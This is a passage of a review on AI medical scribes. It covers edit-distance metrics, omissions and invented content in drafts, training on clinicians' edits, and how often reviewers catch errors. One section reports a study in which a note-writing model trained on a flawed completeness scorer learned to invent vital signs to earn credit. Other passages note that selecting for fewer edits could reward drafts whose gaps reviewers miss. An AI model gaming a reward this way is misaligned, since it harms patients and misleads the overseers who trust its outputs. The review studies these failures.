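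| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference learning combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Selection among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

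Training the system to imitate the weak user's summaries barely helped, as the theory predicts, because half-corrected texts are poor examples to learn from. A busy clinician who fixes some problems and leaves others is probably more like the weak user than the strong one.

The method in the bottom row automatically favors the model whose drafts people edit least. It tries each of the three trained models on incoming documents, records the edit distances, and increasingly uses the model with the lowest average, with an allowance for models it has tried only a few times. It did not come first in any column, but its largest shortfall from the best method was the smallest of any method's, at 0.159, slightly below the 0.161 for the combined training.

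Choosing between models by how much users edit their drafts can therefore find a lightly edited model within 200 documents. This simulated user, like Gao's, edited to satisfy style preferences, so what else those drafts lost is unknown.

### Learning from clinicians' edits

Clinicians edit for content as well as style, so their edits contain information about missing facts. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) introduced SALT, a method that learns from such edits word by word. It compares the AI's summary with the edited one, then trains the model to make the rejected words less likely and the words in the edited version more likely. On human edits, SALT outperformed direct preference optimization, a standard form of preference learning. SALT can learn from an omission only if the editor noticed and filled it, because otherwise the missing words appear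 in neither version.

Jeong and colleagues object that SALT treats every clinician's edit as a sound target. Their own system classifies edits by asking three questions:

- Does the edit change clinical content, or only format and style?
- If it changes clinical content, do the model's inputs support the change?
- Would clinicians in general want the change, or is it one person's preference?

They further divide clinical edits into those that correct a factual error, fill an omission, condense the text, make a statement more specific, or change how certain a statement sounds.

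The second question matters because the answer is often no. A language model flagged 57% of the 30,000 edited notes as containing an unsupported change. One of the researchers then checked 20 notes and confirmed 80% of the flags. Multiplying the two percentages gives the estimate that 45.6% of edited notes contain such a change. With only 20 notes checked, the true figure could plausibly be from about a third to a half, and higher if the language model missed some. Even if it is a third, training on that many notes could train the model to write information it has no access to.

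Jeong and colleagues simulated such training on hospital discharge summaries, using records of 5,821 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public database. Three small models drafted the section that describes what happened during the stay. GPT-5.5 then played the clinician. It changed each draft's content to match the summary that a real clinician had written for the same stay, then changed the draft's style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and judged all of them reasonable.

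The researchers trained each model to imitate the edited summaries. In one version they used all the edits. In another they first reversed any clinical edit that the patient's earlier notes did not support. The results for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, were:

| Training | Average length in words | Completeness | Share of statements supported by earlier notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | 0.174 | 0.900 |
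| All edits | 280 | 0.331 | 0.753 |
| Supported edits only | 220 | 0.325 | 0.880 |

Training on all the edits nearly doubled completeness, the share of the clinician's content covered by the model's summary, counting only content that the earlier notes support. But the summaries also began to include made-up content, and accuracy, scored separately on a five-point scale, fell from 3.39 to 1.94. When nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays, they found the untrained models' versions better supported in eight.

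Filtering removed most of this damage and kept nearly all of the gain in completeness. In nine of the ten stays, the nurse practitioners judged the summaries from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the originals. As Jeong and colleagues removed a larger share of the unsupported edits, support rose steadily, while completeness stayed between 0.325 and 0.347. The unsupported edits had therefore taught the model to invent content without making it noticeably better at finding what was in the records.

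A stricter filter also removed edits that seemed to reflect personal taste. This shortened Qwen's summaries to 177 words but reduced the improvement in content. However, the software was poor at recognizing personal taste and matched experts' judgments on only 13 of 25 edits.

These results are good evidence that training on edits doesn't inevitably make drafts shorter and less complete. All three models wrote longer summaries after training, and completeness generally improved even with the filter. This happened because the edits in the training data added missing content. Qwen's drafts averaged 107 words and their edited versions 305, and filling omissions was the most common kind of edit.

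GPT-5.5, acting as the simulated clinician, had instructions to add every clinical detail that appeared only in the real clinician's summary. It missed no omissions (in the earlier model, r was 1), so even an edit count would have favored complete drafts. Had it filled only one gap in ten, the edited summaries would have looked much more like the drafts, and the models would have learned much less from imitating them. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may not match what clinicians do under real working conditions. They also trained the models by imitation, so nothing in the experiment rewarded a small edit distance.

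The experiment provides less evidence about hedging, because only about 1% of the simulated edits changed how certain a statement was. GPT-5.5 was instructed to remove generic template text such as "the patient was monitored". A model trained on those edits would learn to avoid such statements, but only because the reviewer deleted them.

The summaries were also still incomplete after training. Qwen's, which scored 0.325, left out about two-thirds of the supported content that the clinicians had thought worth including.

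### Optimizing a flawed completeness score

If edits reveal too few omissions, a company could train the drafting model on a direct score for completeness. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows how that can go wrong. Qwen3-4B wrote visit notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and Qwen3-8B gave each note up to two points for each of nine elements, including symptoms, vital signs and plan. No physicians rated the notes, but GPT-5.6 Terra acted as a stricter reference, rating overall quality and counting invented measurements.

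The completeness scorer gave credit for vital signs without reliably checking that anyone had mentioned them. In one visit, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked "completely normal", but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other normal readings. The scorer gave the note 18 out of 18, while the reference model rated its quality at 0.5 out of 1 and counted six invented values.

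Before the main training runs, the researchers tried to correct the scorer. They had another model rewrite the scorer's instructions based on eight notes and the reference model's ratings of them. When those notes came from the untrained note-writer, the correction failed. By the end of training, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs had risen from 1.6% to 19.8%. The original scorer's completeness score rose from 0.830 to 0.875, while the reference model's quality rating fell from 0.651 to 0.563. In a single run with no correction, 15 of 64 notes had at least three invented vital signs.

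This failure is the opposite of omission. The score rewarded drafts for including vital signs, so the trained system included them whether or not they were true. The invented readings resemble template text, since 120/80 would fit many patients, and a hurried reviewer might well accept them.

The eight notes had been a poor sample because, if only 1.6% of notes contain the problem, a set of eight has about a 12% chance of including even one example. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead used what they call envelope sampling. They drew eight notes from a model they had already trained against the flawed scorer, giving extra weight to its less likely outputs. After they corrected the scorer using those notes, only 1.0% of the final notes had three or more invented vital signs, and quality was 0.658, about where it had started. Completeness on the original scorer still rose to 0.852.

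A team that chooses its next model for a low edit rate has a similar sampling problem. If it checks completeness only on drafts from its current model, it may see few of the omissions that become common in the next model's drafts.

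## Experiments on what drafts omit and what reviewers notice

Researchers need to know what happened at a visit, without relying on the reviewer, to find omissions that don't appear in edit records. Several groups have therefore used scripted or recorded consultations. Some counted omissions in the drafts, and others planted errors to see how many a reviewer would catch.

### What drafts leave out

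Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes on 11 scripts adapted from real outpatient visits. A medical resident read the doctor's lines and a researcher read the patient's while the scribe listened. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents then searched the drafts for errors, and two reviewers sorted the errors by type:

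| Type of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 | 33 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong statement | 4 | 6 |
| Inappropriate addition | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 66 | 61 |

Omissions made up 83% of product A's errors and 54% of product B's. The true shares may be higher, because the table includes only omissions that the residents noticed. They had just read the script aloud, so they probably remembered it better than a doctor at lunchtime remembers the first patient of the morning.

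*One note in three* cites two other simulations with similar results. Omissions made up 76% of errors across five scribes in one, and 86% of errors in notes written by ChatGPT in the other.

Omissions are more common than false statements but less often dangerous. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, reports omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences and invented content in 1.47% of note sentences. About 44% of the inventions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions, so an invention was about 2.6 times as likely to be serious. In the earlier lisinopril example, omitting uncertain items was the better choice only if a false statement did more than eleven times as much harm as an omission. The share of serious errors is a rough guide to total harm, but a ratio of 2.6 is well below that threshold.

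Clinicians' own notes also have gaps, so the fairest test compares AI and clinician notes on the same visits. Reddy and colleagues did this for the US Veterans Health Administration. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters then scored the notes on ten qualities without knowing who or what had written them.

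The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a back pain visit with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes averaged 20.3, according to the clinical reference site Epocrates. A news report in Federal Practitioner describes especially large gaps in thoroughness, organization and usefulness. Thoroughness is the closest of these to completeness, but it is a rater's impression rather than a count of missing facts. The clinicians were also working outside a real clinic, and nobody edited the AI drafts before the raters saw them.

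Other comparisons are more favorable to AI. O'Kane and colleagues cite one in which AI omitted less than clinicians but invented more. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some of these facts may not have belonged in the note, since a good note is much shorter than the conversation.

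### How the standard changes the count

*One note in three* shows how much an error count depends on the reviewers' instructions. It put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes and found 5,898 possible errors that it rated important enough to review. Two AI models then examined each one, with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 errors remained, in 31.3% of the notes.

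To test the instructions, the researchers took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and compared four ways of reviewing them:

| Reviewer | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject where defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| Milder model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both models, with a third settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
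| Stricter model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

With the milder instruction, the same model upheld more than eight times as many errors in the same notes. Depending on which instruction it used, a vendor could truthfully report that 28% or 97% of its notes contain an error.

The strict instruction led the reviewing models to reject an especially large share of possible omissions. Across the full audit, they upheld 24.6% of the possible inventions from the search for invented content but only 6.1% of the possible omissions from the search for missing facts. At the higher rate, the search for missing facts would have yielded about 315 omissions instead of 78. This helps explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the audit's errors, compared with 54% to 86% in the studies that used human reviewers.

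The researchers looked more closely at 40 of the rejected omissions. In 17, the missing fact was not important enough, and in 10, it appeared somewhere else in the note. Whether those 10 should count as omissions depends on how people use the note. A pharmacist who checks only the allergy section would miss an allergy mentioned only under the patient's history.

Two clinicians, working separately, also judged 13 possible errors of various kinds that the models had rated important but rejected. They considered all 13 genuine, which suggests the strict count is too low. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these sessions, so they may have been inclined to accept anything presented as an error.

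Counted by note, the strict audit found omissions in 15.4%, close to the 18% that physicians reported in Taylor's pilot with real patients.

Clinicians often disagree about omissions even when someone points them out. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently reviewed possible omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. When a signed document lacks a fact, the edit record therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer missed the omission or decided that the fact didn't belong.

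### Recognition and memory

When a draft wrongly says "left knee", reading it may remind the doctor that the patient pointed to the right one. If the draft leaves out that the knee gave way, the doctor has to recall that unprompted and then realize that it isn't in the note. Biro argues that this may make omissions the hardest errors to find, especially when clinicians review their notes after seeing several patients.

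Template text could make the problem worse. The AI researcher Maxim Topaz told Federal Practitioner that scribes tend to "fill gaps with plausible-sounding language", which can hide omissions. A doctor would probably stop at a blank plan, but one that ends with "discussed next steps with patient" looks finished. This is an expert's opinion, and none of the experiments here compared blank gaps with gaps filled by template text.

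Psychologists have found that absences are hard to notice even in simple tasks. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that differed by one small feature, such as a star. The birds learned readily if the feature appeared on the display that earned food. If it appeared only on the other display, so that its absence signaled food, most of them failed. Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) found this "feature-positive effect" in human adults too, who worked out a rule much faster when it depended on a symbol's presence than on its absence.

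A related finding, omission neglect, is that people who receive incomplete information tend to treat it as nearly complete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how likely each was. Some people saw a version without several major causes. This group should have added the likelihood of the missing causes to the category "all other problems", but added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, so knowing a subject well doesn't necessarily help people see what is missing.

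These tasks are very different from reviewing a note about a visit the reviewer attended. The results make it plausible that reviewers notice gaps less often than false statements (that r is lower than d in the earlier model), but they can't show how large the difference is.

A small experiment with clinicians fits the same explanation. *CARE* (2026) tested software that gives reviewers something to recognize by pointing out possible omissions in medical summaries. Three clinicians reviewed summaries with and without it, and all three marked more of the true omissions themselves when they had it. They marked about the same number of passages per review either way (33.6 with the software and 33.2 without), so they seem to have chosen better rather than marked more. This is weak evidence because the experiment involved only three clinicians and no real patients.

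### Messages with planted errors

Biro also led a simulation of how doctors review AI-drafted messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited drafts replying to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- One misspelled the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
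- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One responded to a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with generic advice about stomach viruses.

The first two drafts contained wrong text, and the last two omitted a warning. The ketoacidosis draft had template text where the warning should have been.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

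Fifteen doctors missed the ketoacidosis. At most nine doctors could have sent that draft unedited, so at least six of the fifteen changed something else in it and still left out the warning. A hospital that counted edits would have recorded those six messages as reviewed and improved.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the doctors caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The other published figures allow a rough estimate of the two rates. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. If five doctors caught the ketoacidosis, about seven must have caught each of the other errors. That makes 14 of 40 possible catches (35%) for the wrong statements and 12 of 40 (30%) for the omissions.

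If those rates applied to clinical notes, selecting for few edits would usually favor complete drafts. In the lisinopril example, with d at 0.35 and r at 0.30, including the uncertain sentence would result in 1.4 edited words on average, compared with 6 for omitting it. Including it would also give a higher unedited share. Omission would score better only on measures that ignore insertions. The argument that edit counts reward omission therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers are worse at noticing gaps.

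The message simulation is weak evidence that they aren't. With 40 chances to catch each kind of error, the five-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Two examples of each kind also can't represent everything a draft might get wrong or leave out.

More importantly, the doctors could read the symptoms in the patient's message during the review, so they did not have to remember a visit. To catch the ketoacidosis, they had to recognize a dangerous pattern in that message. Both omissions also involved emergencies, which doctors train to look for. They would probably be less likely to notice that a note had left out advice to stay off work.

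The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If serious errors are rarer in daily use than in this study, where four of the 18 drafts had them, reviewers may catch even fewer of both kinds of error in practice.

Review can work much better than this. O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition only transcribes what someone said, while a scribe also omits some of it. In the studies that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collected, human reviewers caught between about 25% and 92% of errors, depending on the task and whether they could consult the source.

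A more direct test would be to plant omissions and false statements in notes of real or simulated visits and have the clinicians who conducted those visits review them. No such experiment appears to exist. *One note in three* did not measure what signing clinicians catch, but describes a study of that question as the obvious next step.

### When edit distance works well

One experiment gives good reason to take edit distance seriously. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had five general practitioners listen to 57 mock consultations and correct five notes for each. AI models wrote four of the notes and the doctor who had conducted the consultation wrote the fifth, but the practitioners didn't know that any were written by a human. After correcting the notes, they listed every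 false statement and omission.

The researchers compared 18 kinds of automatic measure with the doctors' judgments. Each measure scored a note by its similarity to three reference texts: the original doctor's note, the corrected draft and the reviewing doctor's own notes. The table gives rank correlations for three of the best measures, using the average score across the three references. BertScore uses a language model to compare meaning, and METEOR counts matching words.

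| Measure | Editing time | All errors | False statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.566 | 0.531 |
| BertScore | 0.571 | 0.710 | 0.530 | 0.645 |
| METEOR | 0.529 | 0.674 | 0.429 | 0.668 |

Levenshtein distance, which only counts changed characters, did about as well overall as much more sophisticated measures. It was the best of the three measures at tracking editing time and false statements, but the worst at tracking omissions. The difference on omissions nearly disappears if each note is scored against whichever reference gives the best score. When the reference was the corrected draft, which is what a vendor would have, Levenshtein distance's correlation with editing time rose to 0.780, compared with 0.688 for BertScore.

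In this study, drafts with more omissions took longer to edit, as they should if an edit count is to be a fair measure of quality. Editing time had a correlation of 0.781 with the number of omissions and 0.599 with the number of false statements, probably because typing a missing fact takes longer than fixing a wrong one.

But the doctors had a lot of help finding those gaps. Before seeing any draft, they listened to the consultation and took notes, which stayed on the screen while they edited. They could also go back to the audio. They received training, spent about 30 hours each on the task over eight weeks, and had weekly sessions in which the researchers watched them work. They were mostly comparing a draft with their own notes, so they had much less to remember than a doctor who signs a note between patients.

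The doctors built their lists of omissions by copying passages from the editing screen after correcting a draft. A gap they overlooked therefore added nothing to the edit distance and would not normally have appeared on the list. The correlation shows that edit distance tracks the omissions reviewers notice, but the study did not measure the ones they miss.

Even with the recording available, the doctors often disagreed about how many facts were missing. Their agreement on the number of omissions was 0.374 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.541 for false statements. Moramarco and colleagues attributed this partly to some doctors writing thorough notes while others record only the most important facts. They averaged all five doctors' judgments, which reduced the effect of such differences. In ordinary use, one person reviews each note, so the edit count depends much more on that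 person's habits.

Finally, nobody had selected the AI models for few edits. The ten models differed in their training data and in how the researchers filtered the transcripts and notes. Notes with more false statements also tended to have more omissions (correlation 0.467). As long as the two rise and fall together, measuring one gives some information about the other. Selecting models for few edits could weaken that link by favoring models that make fewer visible errors but omit more.

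The two scribes that Biro tested show how this could mislead a buyer. Product A made slightly more errors than product B, but most of them were omissions. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the text and 10% of the omissions, as in the earlier model. They would then make about 14 corrections to product A's 22 notes and about 26 corrections to product B's notes. A hospital that chose the product with fewer corrections would pick product A, even though it left out 55 items and product B left out 33. At the rates from the message simulation, each product would get about 20 corrections. Product B would get fewer corrections only if reviewers caught omissions more than about three-quarters as often as they caught errors in the text.

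## Edit records from AI-drafted clinical notes

Hospitals that keep both the draft and the signed note have a record of what clinicians change in ordinary work. These records cover far more notes than the experiments do, but few include a recording of the visit, so omissions that clinicians didn't correct usually go undetected.

### Ratings and edit counts from one pilot

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try an AI scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes for them. Taylor reports the physicians' own ratings of drafts from this pilot and edit figures from the vendor.

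The hospital asked each physician to rate 20 drafts. Most rated fewer, and together they rated 356. They usually rated a draft on the day of the visit, with a median delay of 3.9 hours. In a short survey, physicians reported whether the draft left out anything they would have included and whether it had any of three other kinds of error. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

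| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real content included by mistake or credited to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Biased wording | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but physicians rated only 11% of them as serious, compared with 22% of invented statements. That ratio of about two is not far from the 2.6 in the review by O'Kane and colleagues. One serious omission was a patient's mention of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Another was a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

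The 18% depends on what physicians could remember a few hours later, so the true share may be higher. But the survey asked directly about omissions, so physicians may have noticed gaps they would have overlooked when signing a note.

Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply edit data for only 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, measured against the length of the final note, and signed 14.9% of the notes without any edits. Editing varied widely among physicians, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

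Physicians edited 85% of notes and 18% of drafts lacked something, but nobody compared the edits and the ratings note by note, so these figures don't show how many of the gaps physicians repaired. Even if both percentages held for all 7,545 notes, every draft with an omission could have been edited, or almost every unedited note could have had an omission. In the second case, physicians would have signed about five in six of the incomplete drafts without editing them.

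Even if the notes had been matched, the vendor's figure would not have shown whether physicians caught omissions, because it combines additions, substitutions and deletions into one percentage. A physician can correct a drug name and still miss that a symptom was left out.

In the pilot, ear, nose and throat specialists were the only group to give every draft they rated a perfect score (26 drafts), yet they also edited the most. In the 21 of their notes with edit data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% for family physicians. Edit counts alone would therefore have suggested that the scribe did worst in this specialty. There were only three of these specialists, and the notes they rated may not be the ones with edit data. The specialists may also have been rewriting for style or adding findings they never said aloud.

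### What clinicians change, and why

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) read the edits in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. The notes covered 73 clinicians, 33 specialties and AI scribes from two vendors. The researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the sample can't show what share of drafts clinicians leave unedited. It contained 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements.

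Eight coders sorted these changes into 713 edited passages and labeled each by subject, with more than one label allowed. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 4% involved a change in how certain a statement sounded.

Counting insertions does not give the number of repaired omissions, because a replacement can also repair one, as when a clinician changed "cramping" to "cramping at night". The coders also had no recordings, so they could not tell whether the patient had said during the visit that the cramping happened at night or the clinician knew it from another source.

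Many edits made a generic draft specific enough for a specialist to use. A hand surgeon replaced general descriptions with measurements for each finger and named the upcoming operation. Cardiologists added how much exertion brought on a symptom and how much the patient could tolerate. In the companion interviews, a subspecialist told Guo and colleagues that the drafts sounded as if an internist had written them. Another clinician complained about a draft that mentioned a "fractured wrist" but not where the fracture was or what surgery followed. These drafts were true but, much like template text, too general to help with follow-up care.

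Interviewees also described omissions. Drafts skipped questions the clinician had asked about other symptoms and tended to leave out screening questions unless the answer was positive. Some drafts kept a patient's first account after she had corrected it. Several clinicians now compensate by talking to the scribe during the visit. If a patient points to a rash, one of them says aloud that it is on the right arm. This habit reduces the need for editing because the recording now contains the fact, but the edit rate would fall without any improvement in the model.

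Clinicians add some details mainly for people outside the clinic, so whether a draft is complete depends partly on who will read it. An oncologist adds details of the consent discussion because billing requires them. A neurosurgeon makes sure the history states how many weeks of physical therapy the patient has tried, because insurers want that before they approve an operation.

When clinicians changed how certain a claim was, they often softened it. "Due to" became "likely due to", and a firm diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, became a suspected drug reaction after a blood test came back negative. But in the much larger University of California data, Zhou and colleagues found that hedging did not change in the reworded text of about 90% of sections. When endocrinologists and urologists did change the hedging, their edits on average made the text more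 certain.

### Additions that repair omissions

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) studied the transcripts, drafts and final notes from 248 visits in which 20 emergency doctors at a Melbourne hospital used a scribe. For each passage that a doctor had added, the researchers used a language model to help check whether the information was already in the transcript. If it was, the draft had omitted something it could have included.

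| Section of the note | Passages added | Already in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| History of the presenting complaint | 195 | 158 (81%) |
| Management plan | 193 | 148 (77%) |
| Impression (the doctor's assessment) | 154 | 147 (95%) |
| Social history | 113 | 90 (80%) |
| Past medical history | 112 | 93 (83%) |
| Medications | 105 | 86 (82%) |
| Total | 872 | 722 (83%) |

The doctors therefore corrected about three omissions per note. Some transcripts included dictation, so a few of the omitted details may have been dictated to the scribe. The scribe's maker supplied the software and is listed among the authors' affiliations. If anything, this makes the count more believable, because it reflects poorly on the company's own product.

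The other 150 additions were not in the transcript. If they had been spread randomly across the notes, about 45% of the notes would have contained at least one, though real additions probably cluster in fewer notes. The 45% figure happens to match Jeong and colleagues' estimate, for another product, of the share of edited notes with unsupported additions.

Edit counts registered these omissions well, at least the ones the doctors repaired. The doctors added 18,140 words to drafts totaling 44,589 and deleted 2,274. Dividing all the edited words by the reported final length gives an edit rate of about 38%. (The word counts don't quite add up. Draft plus additions minus deletions comes to about 60,500 words, but the paper reports a final total of 54,140.)

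The doctors kept 95% of the draft's words but also repaired 722 omissions. A measure that ignores additions would have excluded those repairs, so a vendor could have advertised 95% retention for these notes.

Akhlaghi and colleagues do not report how many omissions remained in the notes after editing, so nobody can tell whether selecting this scribe for few edits would make its drafts more or less complete. They had all the texts needed to look for facts that were in the transcript and in neither version of the note, but their aim was to measure uptake and time saved.

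### Long drafts and the case for cutting them

The Melbourne drafts had a median of only 168 words, and doctors mostly added to them. Clinicians at Irvine mostly cut text from their drafts. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, counted everyday and clinical health terms in 71,173 draft sections and their final versions. Everyday terms fell by 28% and clinical terms by 29%.

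Those totals probably overstate how much a typical note was cut. The average note lost 30 everyday terms but the median note lost 18, so a minority of heavily cut notes accounts for much of the drop. Zhou and colleagues excluded sections whose final text was blank, but Cho and colleagues don't mention doing so. If they counted unused drafts as deletions, that would exaggerate the cuts. In an earlier analysis, the same group called the shortening of notes modest.

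Clinicians cut the most from the history section, where they deleted about 19 everyday terms per note and added fewer than 5. In the assessment and plan, they deleted 13 everyday terms and added 8, along with 9 clinical terms. These edits suggest that a draft can include too much of the patient's story and too little of the doctor's reasoning.

How much is cut from a draft also depends on the clinician. Among 207 clinicians with enough notes to compare, 28 restructured drafts drastically and 4 left the number of terms unchanged in every section. Differences between groups of specialties were not statistically significant. A hospital's average edit rate therefore depends partly on which clinicians use the scribe.

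There are good reasons to want shorter notes. Clinicians in the Irvine interviews complained that drafts were too wordy for colleagues or patients to read and repeated information already elsewhere in the chart. Guo and colleagues point out that a longer note takes longer to review and makes important information harder to find. They saw clinicians shorten or remove social details, such as long accounts of a patient's transportation needs, and suggest that the clinicians may be trading completeness for a manageable note. A shorter draft might also make omissions easier to notice, because the reviewer has less to read.

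The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* lists change in note length among its measures of a scribe's usefulness. Its benchmark values are meant as reference points, and it recommends that each organization set thresholds from its own baseline. That seems sensible, given how different the Melbourne and Irvine drafts were.

It is less clear whether shortening a note improves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes simulated consultations in which physicians reviewed notes written by an AI system called g-AMIE. Many of their edits made the notes more concise, and some removed the reasons for the list of possible diagnoses. Independent raters found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. The physicians may have cut text that did no harm, or their edits may have saved reading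 time without improving the diagnoses.

A brief draft that gets few edits may be a good draft. Deleting a repeated plan loses no information, but deleting the only mention of a symptom does, and it barely shortens the note, since "denies calf swelling" is only three words.

### What a gap means for the next clinician

Suppose a patient with chest pain says her calves are not swollen, which makes a blood clot somewhat less likely, and the signed note doesn't mention it. The next doctor can't tell whether she denied swelling or nobody asked. He may repeat the question, if the patient is there, or he may assume a colleague would have written down anything important.

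An omission can also spread. John Lee, in *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, described a physician who takes five seconds between patients to sign a note that lacks a symptom. The omission is then in the legal record and in every system that draws on it. Sorin and Klang (2026) similarly argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that small errors can compound because staff and software copy, summarize and code signed notes, and other AI tools read them again.

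AI scribes could carry an omission from one note to the next. Abridge's system uses earlier visit notes when it drafts a new one, according to *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026). If a symptom is missing from a patient's March note and the patient doesn't mention it again in June, the June draft will probably leave it out too.

Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, showed two treatment plans for lupus at the same workshop. The plan written before AI scribes were introduced explained that the priority was to reduce the patient's exposure to steroids. It gave a lower dose of another drug to return to if her stomach symptoms came back, and it recommended a dermatologist if her facial swelling did. The later plan listed only doses and a referral, without reasons. A doctor who takes over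 with only the later plan knows what the patient should take, but not what to do if the plan stops working or which drug her specialist most wanted to reduce.

Yazdany does not use the scribe for the plan, because writing it is part of how she thinks through a case. She chose her examples as illustrations and did not compare matched visits, but they fit the term counts from Irvine, where clinicians added proportionally more to the plan than to the history. Notes can lose reasoning even as they get longer. Her typical history section had grown from three lines to several paragraphs, and progress notes became about 5% longer on average.

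Reasons in a note also help later readers catch mistakes. In another of Yazdany's cases, she and the patient had decided to stop the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects, and the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." That instruction looks routine on its own, but if the same note describes the side effects, a pharmacist or another doctor might notice that something is wrong.

None of these sources documents a case in which an uncorrected omission injured a patient. The physicians' severity ratings at Davis show the potential for harm, but how often harm occurs is unknown.

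### Whether these drafts look selected for few edits

Clinicians editing the Irvine drafts softened claims that were too certain and cut a great deal of text. If vendors had already selected their scribes strongly for few edits, the drafts should have hedged more of those claims and contained little that clinicians routinely delete.

The overconfidence is better evidence against strong selection than the wordiness, which is harder to interpret because padding can lower an edit rate. But the overconfidence is still limited evidence, because changes in certainty appeared in only 29 of the 713 passages at Irvine. A vendor that fixed all 29 would not have reduced editing by much.

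Frequent omissions and generic wording have simpler explanations, although they also fit the concern. Audio doesn't record where a patient pointed, so a scribe that relies on it can miss that detail. Wording may be generic because one product serves dozens of specialties. Abridge also runs software that checks each claim in a draft against the transcript and rewrites or removes those it flags as unsupported. Removing these claims prevents inventions, but it can also omit true statements when the audio was poor, so omissions can occur even if nobody counts edits.

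Aslim and colleagues report that the vendor Abridge does not automatically update its models from physicians' edits, and that licensed clinicians compare notes from the new and old models blind before a release. The company's live tests could still favor models whose notes get fewer edits, but probably not by much. Other vendors may work differently.

Changes in edit rates over time are harder to interpret. Aslim and colleagues followed 1,868 physicians at a large health network between May 2024 and November 2025. The physicians accepted 80% to 90% of the AI scribe's text unchanged, and they accepted more of it as they gained experience. Aslim and colleagues think the physicians were learning to structure their visits to suit the scribe. That would be an improvement, and it fits what clinicians at Irvine said about speaking findings aloud. But the physicians, who by then were seeing five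 or six more patients a month, could also have been checking less carefully.

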